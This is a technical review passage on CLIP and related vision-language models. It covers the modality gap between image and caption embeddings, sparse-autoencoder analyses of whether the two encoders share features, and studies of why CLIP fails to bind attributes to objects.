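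The team then subtracted the bonus from the scores, which spread predictions over more classes and recovered much of the lost accuracy. They present this as causal evidence, but the result follows largely from the algebra, because removing the third term restores the original ranking apart from the effect of rescaling. The correlation is more informative because it shows the bonus is large enough in practice to determine which classes attract the errors.

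The result also depends on the method used to remove the gap. Sharma and Saxena compared four methods on CLIP and SigLIP models. "Mixed retrieval" means searching a collection that contains both images and captions.

| What they removed | Classification accuracy | Image-caption retrieval (recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
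| Everything along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| The same, then rescaled to length 1 | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Each set's own mean, then rescaled | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Subtracting each set's own mean closes the gap but improves classification. The class bonuses suggest a reason. If $\mu_x$ is the average image and $\mu_t$ the average caption, subtracting both means gives class $c$ a bonus of $-\mu_x\cdot t_c$, which penalises captions that match every image fairly well. Sato and colleagues' shift at $\alpha=0.5$ gives it

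$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_x\cdot t_c+\tfrac12\,\mu_t\cdot t_c$$

The second part rewards captions for being close to the average caption, which has nothing to do with the image.

Yi and colleagues tried another way to reduce the gap, projecting the image and text embeddings onto a small part of the subspace they share. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the angle from 75 to 5 degrees and accuracy from 89.0% to 86.4%. A simple shift reduced the angle to 7 degrees and accuracy to 81.0%. Their theory predicts perfect matching after the projection, so the loss of accuracy shows that CLIP doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. They suspect that CLIP violates the assumption that distances between images equal the distances between their captions.

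### Training a model without a gap

Mager and colleagues also changed the training by swapping the image and caption in a small share of each batch's pairs, so that some comparisons were between two images or two captions. With these swaps, moving all the images away from all the captions no longer helps. They fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on MS-COCO with this and other methods.

| Training | Gap | ImageNet accuracy | Right caption ranked first |
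|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.88 | 51.9% | 75.8% |
| Usual loss, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 15.5% | 49.7% |
| Fahim and colleagues' added terms | 0.12 | 43.6% | 76.3% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 54.0% | 75.8% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 46.3% | 75.2% |

Two of these models have the same gap but differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, so the gap is a poor guide to accuracy. (The paper's text instead gives a gap of 0.15 for Fahim and colleagues' terms.) All five models do much worse than the original ViT-B/16, which reached 68.3% in an earlier comparison. Swapping 1% of the pairs may therefore have limited the damage from fine-tuning rather than improved on CLIP.

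Fahim and colleagues reported that their added terms improved classification, but they had replaced the encoders' final projections with smaller, randomly initialised ones. In 128 dimensions, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 13% to between 14% and 15%.

Closing the gap is more useful when images and captions are clustered together. If all the captions are far from all the images, a clustering algorithm is likely to separate captions from images before it separates cats from dogs. Grassucci and colleagues trained a model with loss terms that pull matching pairs together and spread different pairs apart. On MS-COCO, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.03. V-measure, a clustering score scaled here from 0 to 100, rose from 13.0 to 23.6.

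The smaller gap may not explain the whole gain. With a fixed temperature, the gap fell to 0.12, but the clustering score stayed at 13.0. The new terms also change how the pairs spread out, which could improve clustering directly. The share of searches that ranked the right match first fell from 74.6% to 70.3%, although the paper describes retrieval as largely unaffected.

### Whether two images can be compared

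Many applications judge whether two images are similar by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. Sharma and Saxena say that how to interpret these comparisons is contested. They cite a 2025 paper by Mistretta and colleagues, whose title refers to "intra-modal misalignment" in CLIP, and a 2026 paper by Herzog and Wang.

CLIP's loss never compares two images, which is a clear reason to doubt that the cosine between their embeddings measures how similar they are. Suppose that every caption embedding lies along the first of two dimensions. The images (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) then get identical scores with every caption, but their cosine with each other is −0.28. Nothing in the loss directly makes the second dimension match anyone's idea of similarity. Yi and colleagues estimate that images and captions share only 212 of 512 dimensions, which suggests that real image embeddings can also differ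 in ways that don't affect their caption scores.

However, a dimension that caption embeddings don't use could hold visual detail that captions rarely mention, such as the exact pose of an animal, rather than just noise. In that case, keeping the dimension would improve image comparisons for some purposes.

Mager and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the objects in an image from its embedding and scored them by mean average precision. The score was 18.2 after fine-tuning with the usual loss and 28.9 when half the pairs were swapped, so the image-to-image comparisons that swapping adds may help. But the score reached 70.5 with the usual loss at a high temperature, without any such comparisons. The low scores may therefore be due to a low temperature bunching the embeddings tightly. A classifier trained for a limited time may also struggle with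 bunched embeddings even if the distances between them are informative.

The cone effect makes raw cosine similarities hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between MS-COCO images in the final layer of CLIP's vision transformer, so a value of 0.5 doesn't show that two images are alike. Subtracting the average image embedding corrects for this, but it can change which image is the nearest neighbour.

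To test whether the distances are reliable, one could split each image embedding into a part that caption embeddings can match and a part they can't. One could then check which part's distances agree better with people's similarity judgements, or with similarity scores from a separate image model such as DINOv2. If only the first part's distances agreed, discarding the second part should improve image search.

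## Testing whether images and captions use the same features

A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" can get similar embeddings in two ways. Both encoders might represent "dog" with the same direction in the joint embedding space, or each might have its own direction, with the two less than 90 degrees apart. Write the image embedding $x$ and the caption embedding $y$ as sums of features:

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i$$

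Here $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the strengths of concept $i$ in the image and the caption, and $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are the directions the two encoders use for it. We want to know whether $\phi_i=\psi_i$. We can't tell from the cosine between $x$ and $y$, because a value of 0.30 could come from two directions 73 degrees apart, or from one shared direction when the photograph contains many things the caption leaves out.

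Researchers have tried writing image embeddings as sums of word embeddings. They have also trained one sparse dictionary on images and captions together, or trained a separate dictionary for each and compared the features that match.

### Writing an image as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduce SpLiCE in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. The method describes an image with a few entries, typically 5 to 20, from a fixed dictionary of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in LAION captions. Each entry has a weight, which they don't allow to be negative because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

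The modality gap makes such a sum impossible without preparation. Suppose that every word embedding has a positive component along some direction and the image embedding has a negative one. Adding up words with positive weights can only give a positive component, so no choice of words reaches the image. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average word embedding from each word, and scales the results back to length 1. It then solves

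$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $z$ is the centred image, the columns of $C$ are the centred words and $w$ holds their weights. Leaving out the centring made the descriptions worse on all three measures the team used.

After centring, the average cosine between MS-COCO images and captions is about zero, as it is within each set. The team concludes that the two sets are aligned, but centring removes a constant difference between them and doesn't show that the remaining directions agree. For any two sets of vectors, subtracting each set's mean makes the average dot product between them zero, even if the vectors come from unrelated networks.

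On OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, image embeddings rebuilt from the chosen words kept most of the original embeddings' zero-shot accuracy. But their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of embeddings rebuilt from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this difference to non-semantic content, such as lighting or camera angle. It would also arise if images and captions used different directions for the same concept, because zero-shot accuracy depends only on the part of an image embedding that captions can match.

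The words carry the information they name. Removing "glasses" and "eyewear" from the descriptions of celebrity photographs lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The experiment edits the word-based version of the embedding, so it doesn't show that CLIP itself stores information about glasses along the word's direction.

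### One dictionary for both encoders

A learned dictionary doesn't assume that words are the right directions. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 600,000 MS-COCO embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which learns by predicting image patches and text in sequence. For every feature they computed a modality score,

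$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[z_i]}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation. A feature that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models the scores piled up at 0 and 1, and features active almost only for images or almost only for captions accounted for nearly all of the total activation. A score of 0.5 would not by itself prove a shared meaning, since a feature could respond to photographs of baseball and captions about knitting.

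If the features are separate, something else must make a photograph similar to its caption. The team's bridge score measures how much a pair of features contributes:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{caption}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The average is over matching image-caption pairs, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' dictionary vectors. Without the SAE's offset, the sum of $B_{ij}$ over all $i$ and $j$ equals the average dot product between the reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption. Each $B_{ij}$ is therefore the part of that similarity contributed by features $i$ and $j$. A shared feature is paired with itself, so the diagonal's share of the total would measure how much of the similarity comes from shared features.

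High scores often linked one feature to many. For example, an image feature for surfboards connected to a cluster of caption features for related descriptions. But an image feature active on almost every image and a caption feature active on almost every caption can score high together without helping to tell one pair from another. Subtracting the score for randomly mismatched pairs would correct for this.

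Papadimitriou and colleagues then tested whether single-modality features encode only "this is an image" or "this is a caption". They projected embeddings onto each feature's vector and checked how well the projections distinguished images from captions. This worked well for many of the most active features, but accuracy was close to chance for a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The vectors of those features are nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates image embeddings from caption embeddings, even though the features are active for only one of the two.

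They attribute this to the SAE's selection step, which keeps only the highest-scoring features. If images consistently score a little higher than captions on a feature, the SAE keeps it for images and drops it for captions. Because the encoder and decoder matrices are separate, a feature's scores can be sensitive to the modality gap even when its dictionary vector is not.

The same study also compared SAEs trained with different random seeds, which the SAE studies of the image encoder had not done. Across five SAEs trained on SigLIP 2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features, the average cosine similarity between best-matched features was only 0.16. It was 0.92 for the 512 most heavily used features in each run, which carry about 99% of the activation. Those 512 account for most of the overall 0.16, so the other features hardly match at all. Some of the rarely used features still looked coherent,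 including one for yaks.

When the training mixture changed from five images per caption to five captions per image, the number of features for each kind of input changed, but the heavily used features stayed much the same. The number of single-modality features therefore depends partly on the mixture. The heavily used features are better evidence because they were stable, but every run minimised the same kind of reconstruction error, and a bias in that objective would produce the same split each time.

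### How a sparse dictionary splits a matching pair

A two-dimensional example shows where such a bias could come from. Suppose a dog photograph has the embedding (0.96, 0.28) and the caption "a dog" has the embedding (0.96, −0.28), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.84. The table compares three dictionaries for these two embeddings.

| Dictionary vectors | Photograph | Caption | Squared error for each | Sum of activations for each |
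|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog photo" (0.96, 0.28), "dog caption" (0.96, −0.28) | 1 × "dog photo" | 1 × "dog caption" | 0 | 1 |
| "dog" (1, 0) | 0.96 × "dog" | 0.96 × "dog" | 0.078 | 0.96 |
| "dog" (1, 0), "image" (0, 1), "caption" (0, −1) | 0.96 × "dog" + 0.28 × "image" | 0.96 × "dog" + 0.28 × "caption" | 0 | 1.24 |

An SAE that allows one active feature per input will learn the top row, the only one that reconstructs both embeddings without error under that limit. An L1 penalty also favors the top row over the bottom one, because its activations have a smaller sum. In the top row, the two embeddings share no active features, although they are very similar. The bottom row reconstructs them just as accurately with a shared "dog" feature.

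One concept is not enough to decide between these descriptions. Suppose that cat photographs lie at (−0.96, 0.28) and cat captions at (−0.96, −0.28), and that cats and dogs are equally common. Images of both animals are then 0.28 above the first axis, and their captions are 0.28 below it. Subtracting each set's mean removes this difference and shows that both encoders use the same directions. Any single-modality features therefore came from the SAE.

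Now suppose the cat photographs and cat captions trade places, so that the photographs lie at (−0.96, −0.28) and the captions at (−0.96, 0.28). The average photograph and the average caption are then both zero, so the modality gap, measured as the distance between them, is zero and centring changes nothing. The photograph and caption of each animal still point in different directions, so the single-modality features in this case reflect a real difference between the encoders.

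### Rewarding an SAE for sharing

If the training objective causes the split, changing the objective should reduce it. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, first prove that a split dictionary always has an alternative. Given a dictionary that splits $n$ pairs with positive cosines, they construct another with $n$ more vectors in which every pair shares a feature and each embedding has at most one more active feature. In the example, the construction would keep "dog photo" and add the perpendicular vector (0.28, −0.96). The caption would then be about 0.84 of "dog photo" plus 0.54 of the new vector.

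The proof allows an extra vector for every training pair, possibly millions, and none of them has to be meaningful. It still shows that a split dictionary is not, by itself, enough to show that CLIP's features are split.

Their group-sparse SAE trains on matching pairs and adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

where $z$ and $w$ are now the SAE's codes for an image and its caption. Using one feature for both costs less than using two. In the example, the split dictionary has a penalty of 2λ and the dictionary with "dog", "image" and "caption" about 1.92λ. A further version also masks the same random features for both members of a pair during training, so that the SAE has to choose from the same remaining set.

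These SAEs were trained on MS-COCO embeddings from OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The table shows how many of the 8,192 features were active at least once on 10,000 unseen pairs from the same dataset.

| SAE | Images only | Captions only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| Group-sparse | 625 | 541 | 6,987 | 39 |
| Group-sparse with masking | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |

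Even in the plain SAE, about two thirds of the features were active for both images and captions. This count overstates sharing, because it includes features that are active on thousands of images and only one caption. Such features still have modality scores close to 1, so the count is consistent with the modality scores.

Zero-shot classification from the codes alone is a more demanding test. With SAEs trained on another set of image-caption pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 30.3% for the plain SAE, 35.4% for the group-sparse SAE and 37.3% for the group-sparse SAE with masking. On CIFAR-10, the three scored 65.7%, 80.8% and 84.2%. The training objective therefore causes part of the split. However, the original embeddings reach 68.6% on ImageNet, so even the best codes lose nearly half of that accuracy.

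The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The group-sparse SAE also has separate offsets for images and captions, whereas Kaushik and colleagues define the plain SAE with one offset for both. Separate offsets alone would centre the two sets, which is enough to produce a shared "dog" in the first version of the cat-and-dog example. The published comparisons don't test separate offsets without the penalty.

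The split also makes it harder to name SAE features after the closest words, since this method assumes that images and captions use nearly the same direction for a concept. Kaushik and colleagues used such names to explain a classifier for blond hair. The masked SAE gave mostly names related to blond women and girls, while the plain SAE was much less successful at identifying the relevant concepts.

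### Two dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the two encoders use different directions for the same concept, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions, so neither had to fit both. They then correlated the activations of every image feature with those of every caption feature across matching image-caption pairs, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the features' vectors.

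In CLIP, an image feature and a caption feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions were about 55 degrees apart, a distance of 0.42. For a pair about policemen, the distance was 0.50. Strongly correlated pairs tended to be closer, but their distances didn't cluster near zero even when the correlation was 0.8 or more. The same pattern appeared in base and large versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2. A constant gap between images and captions probably doesn't explain these distances, because each SAE learns its own offset.

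Retraining noise is a more serious concern, and Lee and colleagues don't report how far apart the vectors of two SAEs trained on the same images would be. The closest available comparison is the cosine of 0.92 between runs for heavily used SigLIP 2 features, well above the 0.58 for baseball. This suggests that common features do differ between images and captions, but rare features barely match even within one modality. The two baseball features may also differ in content. For instance, the image feature might include the grass while the caption feature doesn't.

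The paper also proves that if matching embeddings have a cosine below 1, the two encoders use different directions for at least one concept. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths, but real captions leave things out. If a photograph shows a dog and a sofa equally strongly and the caption mentions only the dog, the cosine is 0.71 even when both encoders use the same two perpendicular directions. The measured distances are therefore better evidence than the proof.

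The team pairs each image feature with one caption feature to maximize the total correlation, so that separate dictionaries can be used together. This renumbers the caption features without changing their vectors. The table gives results for CLIP's ViT-B/32, with 32 active features and the same total number of SAE parameters throughout. Retrieval is the share of MS-COCO searches using only the codes that rank a correct match first.

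| Method | Reconstruction error, MS-COCO | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Separate SAEs reconstruct hardly any better than a shared one, as expected if the shared SAE already uses mostly separate features for images and captions. The group-sparse penalty raises the error by about a sixth. Lee and colleagues derive such an increase for a single concept and an SAE with one active feature. In the dog example, a shared feature gives the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.24, and each embedding then has a squared error of 0.078, as in the middle row of the earlier table. If the SAE can use a second feature, it can avoid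 this error, as in the bottom row. Some of the increase therefore comes from strict sparsity rather than from CLIP.

The gain in retrieval doesn't show that separate training is better, because the matching step uses information about which features occur together, which the plain shared SAE doesn't use. The same matching could be used to pair the shared SAE's image features with its caption features, but the paper doesn't report this. One-to-one matching also leaves out most of the links in a case like the surfboards.

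The team also used captions to find the feature for an object, then added the vector of the matched image feature to the embeddings of photographs without that object. The images nearest to the altered embeddings contained the object more often than with the other methods. The matched features therefore have related meanings even though their directions differ.

### Larger models and looser sparsity

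The advantage of separate dictionaries shrinks in larger models. Each cell below gives image-to-caption retrieval followed by zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | Shared SAE | Shared, group-sparse | Separate, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 6.1%, 15.7% | 7.1%, 26.6% | 16.0%, 25.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.9%, 18.7% | 10.1%, 34.3% | 21.0%, 29.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.2%, 38.9% | 14.2%, 45.0% | 22.6%, 35.9% |
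| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.5%, 50.9% | 23.7%, 53.9% | 27.4%, 42.4% |

In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the lead in retrieval over a plain shared SAE is 0.9 points, which is less than the variation between runs, and the plain SAE scores 8.5 points higher on ImageNet. A shared SAE evidently finds many features that work for both images and captions in this model. Larger encoders also match images to captions better to begin with, so their higher scores don't prove that their image and text directions are closer together.

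Allowing more active features also helps the shared SAE, whose image-to-caption retrieval on CLIP's ViT-B/32 rose from 3.0% with 16 active features to 9.8% with 64. Kaushik and colleagues saw a similar trend on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, where a plain SAE with 2,048 features improved from 28.7% to 35.7% over the same range. These gains would be expected if sparsity causes some of the split, because in the dog example, allowing more active features leaves room for "dog" and "image" as separate features. But more active features also generally preserve more of the embedding, which could raise these scores without any change in how much the two encoders share.

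## Finding where CLIP loses which attribute belongs to which object

Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object. If CLIP embedded a caption by adding up one vector per word, "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" would get the same embedding because they contain the same words, and no image could score higher with one than with the other. Researchers say a model behaves like a bag of words when it treats its input as an unordered collection. CLIP's text encoder has position vectors and attention, so it does more than add up word vectors, but CLIP often does little better than a sum would when captions differ only in their pairings.

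### Swapped and shuffled captions

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large test, a benchmark called ARO. In one part, the model must choose between a photograph's correct caption and one with the adjectives swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose correctly in 62% of 28,748 cases, where guessing gives 50%. Another part swaps the two objects in a relation. CLIP averaged about 60% across relations, but scored only 49% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up about two thirds of the cases.

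They also shuffled the words of every caption in MS-COCO and repeated the retrieval test. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 34.1% of images, compared with 50.3% for normal captions. The paper calls such losses marginal, which understates a drop of about a third, but CLIP still kept most of its score without word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to training. A batch rarely contains two captions that arrange the same words differently, so a model can reach a low contrastive loss without telling such captions apart. When they fine-tuned CLIP on batches with swapped captions and similar-looking images, the new model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attributes and 81% on relations.

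Some of these items can be solved without the image, because the wrong caption often describes something implausible, such as grass eating a horse. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, gave ChatGPT two worked examples and no pictures, and it scored 80% on attributes and 90% on relations, above NegCLIP on both. CLIP's low score still counts as a failure, since it did badly even with this clue available. NegCLIP's improvement is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have taught it to reject odd captions regardless of the image.

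In synthetic scenes, any colour can go with any object, so a model can't use familiar pairings to pick the right caption. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on choosing between correct and swapped captions for such scenes. The model chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR (coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders) and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE (pairs of coloured animals).

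Newer models still have the problem. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how accurately a model handles the parts of a description jointly versus independently. The figures below come from tests that involve relations between objects, at two levels of complexity.

| Model | Level 3: joint | independent | Level 5: joint | independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
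| OpenCLIP | 28.8% | 41.3% | 17.8% | 34.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 18.9% | 33.7% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| NegCLIP | 41.5% | 46.2% | 27.8% | 33.1% |
| CE-CLIP | 49.9% | 38.5% | 33.6% | 23.6% |

CE-CLIP, another fine-tuned variant, does better on the joint version, so the gap doesn't arise simply because joint questions are harder.

### Where the pairing could get lost

The pairing of attributes with objects might be missing from CLIP's image embedding or its caption embedding, or it might be present in both but in forms that cosine similarity can't match. Any of these faults could arise from training on captions that can usually be matched to their images without the pairing. An encoder that drops the pairing needs retraining, whereas a mismatch between two embeddings that both contain it may need only a small correction.

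### Recovering captions from their embeddings

Kamath and colleagues tested the text encoder by itself. They trained a language model, T5-large, on web captions to reconstruct each caption from its embedding alone, then tested it on 18,100 new prompts, many of them deliberately unusual ("a crab lifting a rhino"). It reproduced 28.5% of the prompts exactly from the embeddings of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 13.2% from those of ViT-B/32. For prompts like "an orange cat and a brown dog", the figures were 23.6% and 17.8%. With ViT-L/14, when T5-large recovered all the words of a prompt whose order mattered, it put them in the wrong order 55.5% of the time.

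As a control, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 encoder to compress captions into one vector. The decoder then recovered 92.9% of the prompts, so a single vector can hold them. But the decoder could still miss pairing information that CLIP's embeddings do contain. It was trained only on ordinary web captions, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that it may default to likely sentences, such as "a dog chasing a cat" when the caption was "a cat chasing a dog".

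They then connected recovery to CLIP's behaviour, using pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word. When the decoder failed on either caption, ViT-L/14 picked the wrong photograph for at least one caption 96% of the time. When the decoder succeeded on both, ViT-L/14 still made such an error 59% of the time. They conclude that recoverable text is necessary but not sufficient for a correct match.

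There is better evidence that a recoverable caption is not sufficient for a correct match than that it is necessary. Captions about left and right were both hard to recover from ViT-L/14 and hard for it to match, and this shared difficulty would produce the correlation by itself. In RoBERTa-CLIP, a ViT-B/32 model with a pre-trained text encoder, the text embedding contained position information that the matching didn't use. The decoder recovered 92.3% of its captions like "a cat on the left", yet the model chose the right photographs in only 1% of such pairs, where guessing gives 25%.

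As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues proposed training the text encoder so that its captions can be reconstructed. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) fine-tunes the encoder so that a frozen decoder can produce other captions of the same image from a caption's embedding. Judging by RoBERTa-CLIP, better reconstruction won't help much unless the image embeddings also align with what the text encoder adds.

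### Probing each encoder for the pairing

Koishigarina and colleagues ran an easier test on both encoders. They trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each object. The "cube" probe takes the frozen embedding of a two-object scene and predicts which of eight colours the cube is. A second set of probes does the same for captions.

| Source of the embeddings | CLEVR: image | text | PUG:SPARE: image | text |
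|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 96% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Encoders trained only to list colours | 66% | 85% | not reported | not reported |

The paper compares these results with 12%, the rate for guessing among eight colours. A fairer baseline is a probe given both colours but not which object has which. On CLEVR, it would be right about 56% of the time, because the two objects share a colour in one scene out of eight and it would guess correctly in half of the others. Probes on CLIP's embeddings score far above that too.

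The second row is a control, for which Koishigarina and colleagues trained the encoders from random weights to name the colours present without assigning them to objects. They take the lower scores as confirmation that a bag-of-words model lacks the structure for binding. But the text encoder in the control scored 85%, well above 56%, so it encodes much of the pairing even though its training didn't require it. In a follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), the same three researchers, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, also trained probes on networks with random weights. These probes identified the objects 60% of the time from text and 71% from images, compared with 100% and 96% for the trained ViT-B/32. Attention and MLPs mix their inputs non-linearly, and a linear probe with hundreds of dimensions can exploit the traces of that mixing. Some of the pairing that probes find in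 CLIP would therefore be there without CLIP's training.

A search task gives cleaner evidence for images. Each picture shows many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contain one red sphere. A linear classifier on ViT-L/14's image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. A randomly initialised CLIP stayed at chance, and so did zero-shot classification with captions. Exact counts of red things and cubes could also solve the task, because a red sphere makes red things outnumber cubes, but CLIP would have to count very precisely in a crowded scene.

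Crowding affects the image embedding. As CLEVR scenes grew from two objects to ten, probe accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% on images but stayed above 80% on text.

The 100% for text does not necessarily contradict Kamath and colleagues, because the tasks differ. The probes were trained and tested on captions of the same form and chose among eight colours, while the T5 decoder had to write a whole sentence of a kind it had never seen. The text embedding can contain the pairing in a form that a specialised probe reads easily and a general decoder misses. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) objects that studies of binding in CLIP rely mainly on linear probes. Such probes can miss information stored non-linearly and can also find information that the model never uses.

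### Why the match doesn't use it

A three-number example shows how two embeddings can both contain the pairing and still fail to match on it. Let $b$ be 1 for "red cube, blue sphere" and −1 for the swapped version, and suppose the encoders produce

$$x=(1,\;b_x,\;0),\qquad y=(1,\;0,\;b_y)$$

for image and caption. A probe can read the pairing from either vector. But $x\cdot y=1$ whatever the values of $b_x$ and $b_y$, so the right and wrong captions tie. Exchanging the last two entries of $y$ turns the score into $1+b_xb_y$, which is 2 for the right caption and 0 for the wrong one.

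Koishigarina and colleagues looked for such a correction in the real model. They froze both encoders and replaced the score $x\cdot y$ with $x\cdot Ay$, where $A$ is a learned 768 × 768 matrix. They trained $A$ with CLIP's contrastive loss, adding swapped captions to each batch. The table shows how often the correct caption then scored higher than the swapped one in new scenes.

| Dataset | CLIP | With the linear map | CLIP fully fine-tuned |
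|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% |

A fixed linear map applied to one set of embeddings therefore recovers most of what the comparison had lost. This doesn't show which encoder is at fault, because $x\cdot Ay=(A^{\top}x)\cdot y$, so the correction works equally well on the image embeddings. With the map on the image side, accuracy was 98% and 96%.

The probes' weights support the same conclusion. Before the correction, the image and text probes for the same attributes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. The correction raised these to 0.75 and 0.65. This fits the finding that the encoders often use different directions for the same concept.

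The embeddings may also carry only a weak signal of which attribute belongs to which object. Uselis and colleagues rebuilt ViT-B/32's embeddings of two-object scenes by adding up average vectors. Vectors for single properties, such as colour and shape, explained 84% of the variance for text and 71% for images. Vectors for whole objects, which also capture how attributes are paired, raised this to 92% and 84%. These vectors were allowed to vary with an object's position. When they weren't, the figures for images were 30% and 75%, so it is uncertain how much of the variance the pairing explains. Unlike cosine similarity, a probe can amplify a direction that varies only a little, so it could still detect a weak pairing signal.

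The experiments with the linear map also support Yuksekgonul and colleagues' explanation in terms of training data. On CLEVR, the map reached 95% even without deliberately swapped captions. CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two objects, so ordinary batches often contain two captions that differ only in which attribute goes with which object. Captions of real photographs seldom differ only in this way. On ARO's relations, ViT-B/32 scored 59% with a map trained on MS-COCO without swapped captions and 82% with a map trained with them.

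The 82% isn't clean evidence of binding, though. Image embeddings share a large average component, so the matrix can give each caption a bonus or penalty that hardly depends on the image. That is enough to reject an implausible caption such as "the grass is eating the horse". The map also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%.

### Pairs that training left out

Every colour-shape pair in the CLEVR test had also appeared in training, though in different scenes. Koishigarina and colleagues also tried a dataset from an earlier study that keeps some pairs, such as brown cubes, out of training. Accuracy was 1.29%, but rose to 94.3% when they reshuffled the data so that every pair occurred in training. The map had evidently learned to align familiar pairs without learning a rule that extends to new ones.

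Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation in the follow-up. They found that the embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of a vector for each object, such as "red cube" and "blue sphere". Subtracting the vectors for the two objects in an image cut the probes' accuracy at identifying them from 96% to 1%. Accuracy was still 92% after subtracting the vectors of other objects, and 85% after subtracting only the separate colour and shape vectors. The vector for "red cube" therefore contains something beyond the sum of "red" and "cube", and the probes depend on it.

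Uselis and colleagues then trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene, and tested them on scenes made entirely of colour-shape pairs not seen in training. The predicted embeddings usually encoded the right colours and shapes, with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the pairs. For CLIP's image encoder, they encoded the right pairing at most 20% of the time. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP has something close to a separate entry for each pair, and that two encoders that each memorise their own entries are unlikely to agree on a new one. The failure could partly be due to the small networks, since another kind of model might find a rule they missed. Two decision-tree methods gave a similar result, but such methods extrapolate poorly. All the scenes in this analysis are synthetic.

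### Units in the image encoder

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, look for the cause in individual neurons. They ran 500 simple images of coloured shapes through CLIP's ViT-L/14 and recorded the activations of 24,576 MLP units. For each unit, they counted how often each colour, shape and position occurred in the 30 images that activated it most. One unit in block 16 responded to circles, squares and pink. They argue that such overlap causes CLIP to mix up objects and their attributes, and report that features that share more units lie closer together in the final embedding.

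The evidence linking this overlap to binding is thin. The paper concludes that the overlap is a key bottleneck, but it describes the correlation as weak in its results, and the team didn't alter any units to see whether binding changed. Their error measure is based on whether an embedding lies nearest to the average for the correct single feature. A bag of words could pass this test perfectly, because it only requires telling "red" from "square". The units are the MLP's 1,024 outputs, which are residual-stream coordinates rather than neurons.

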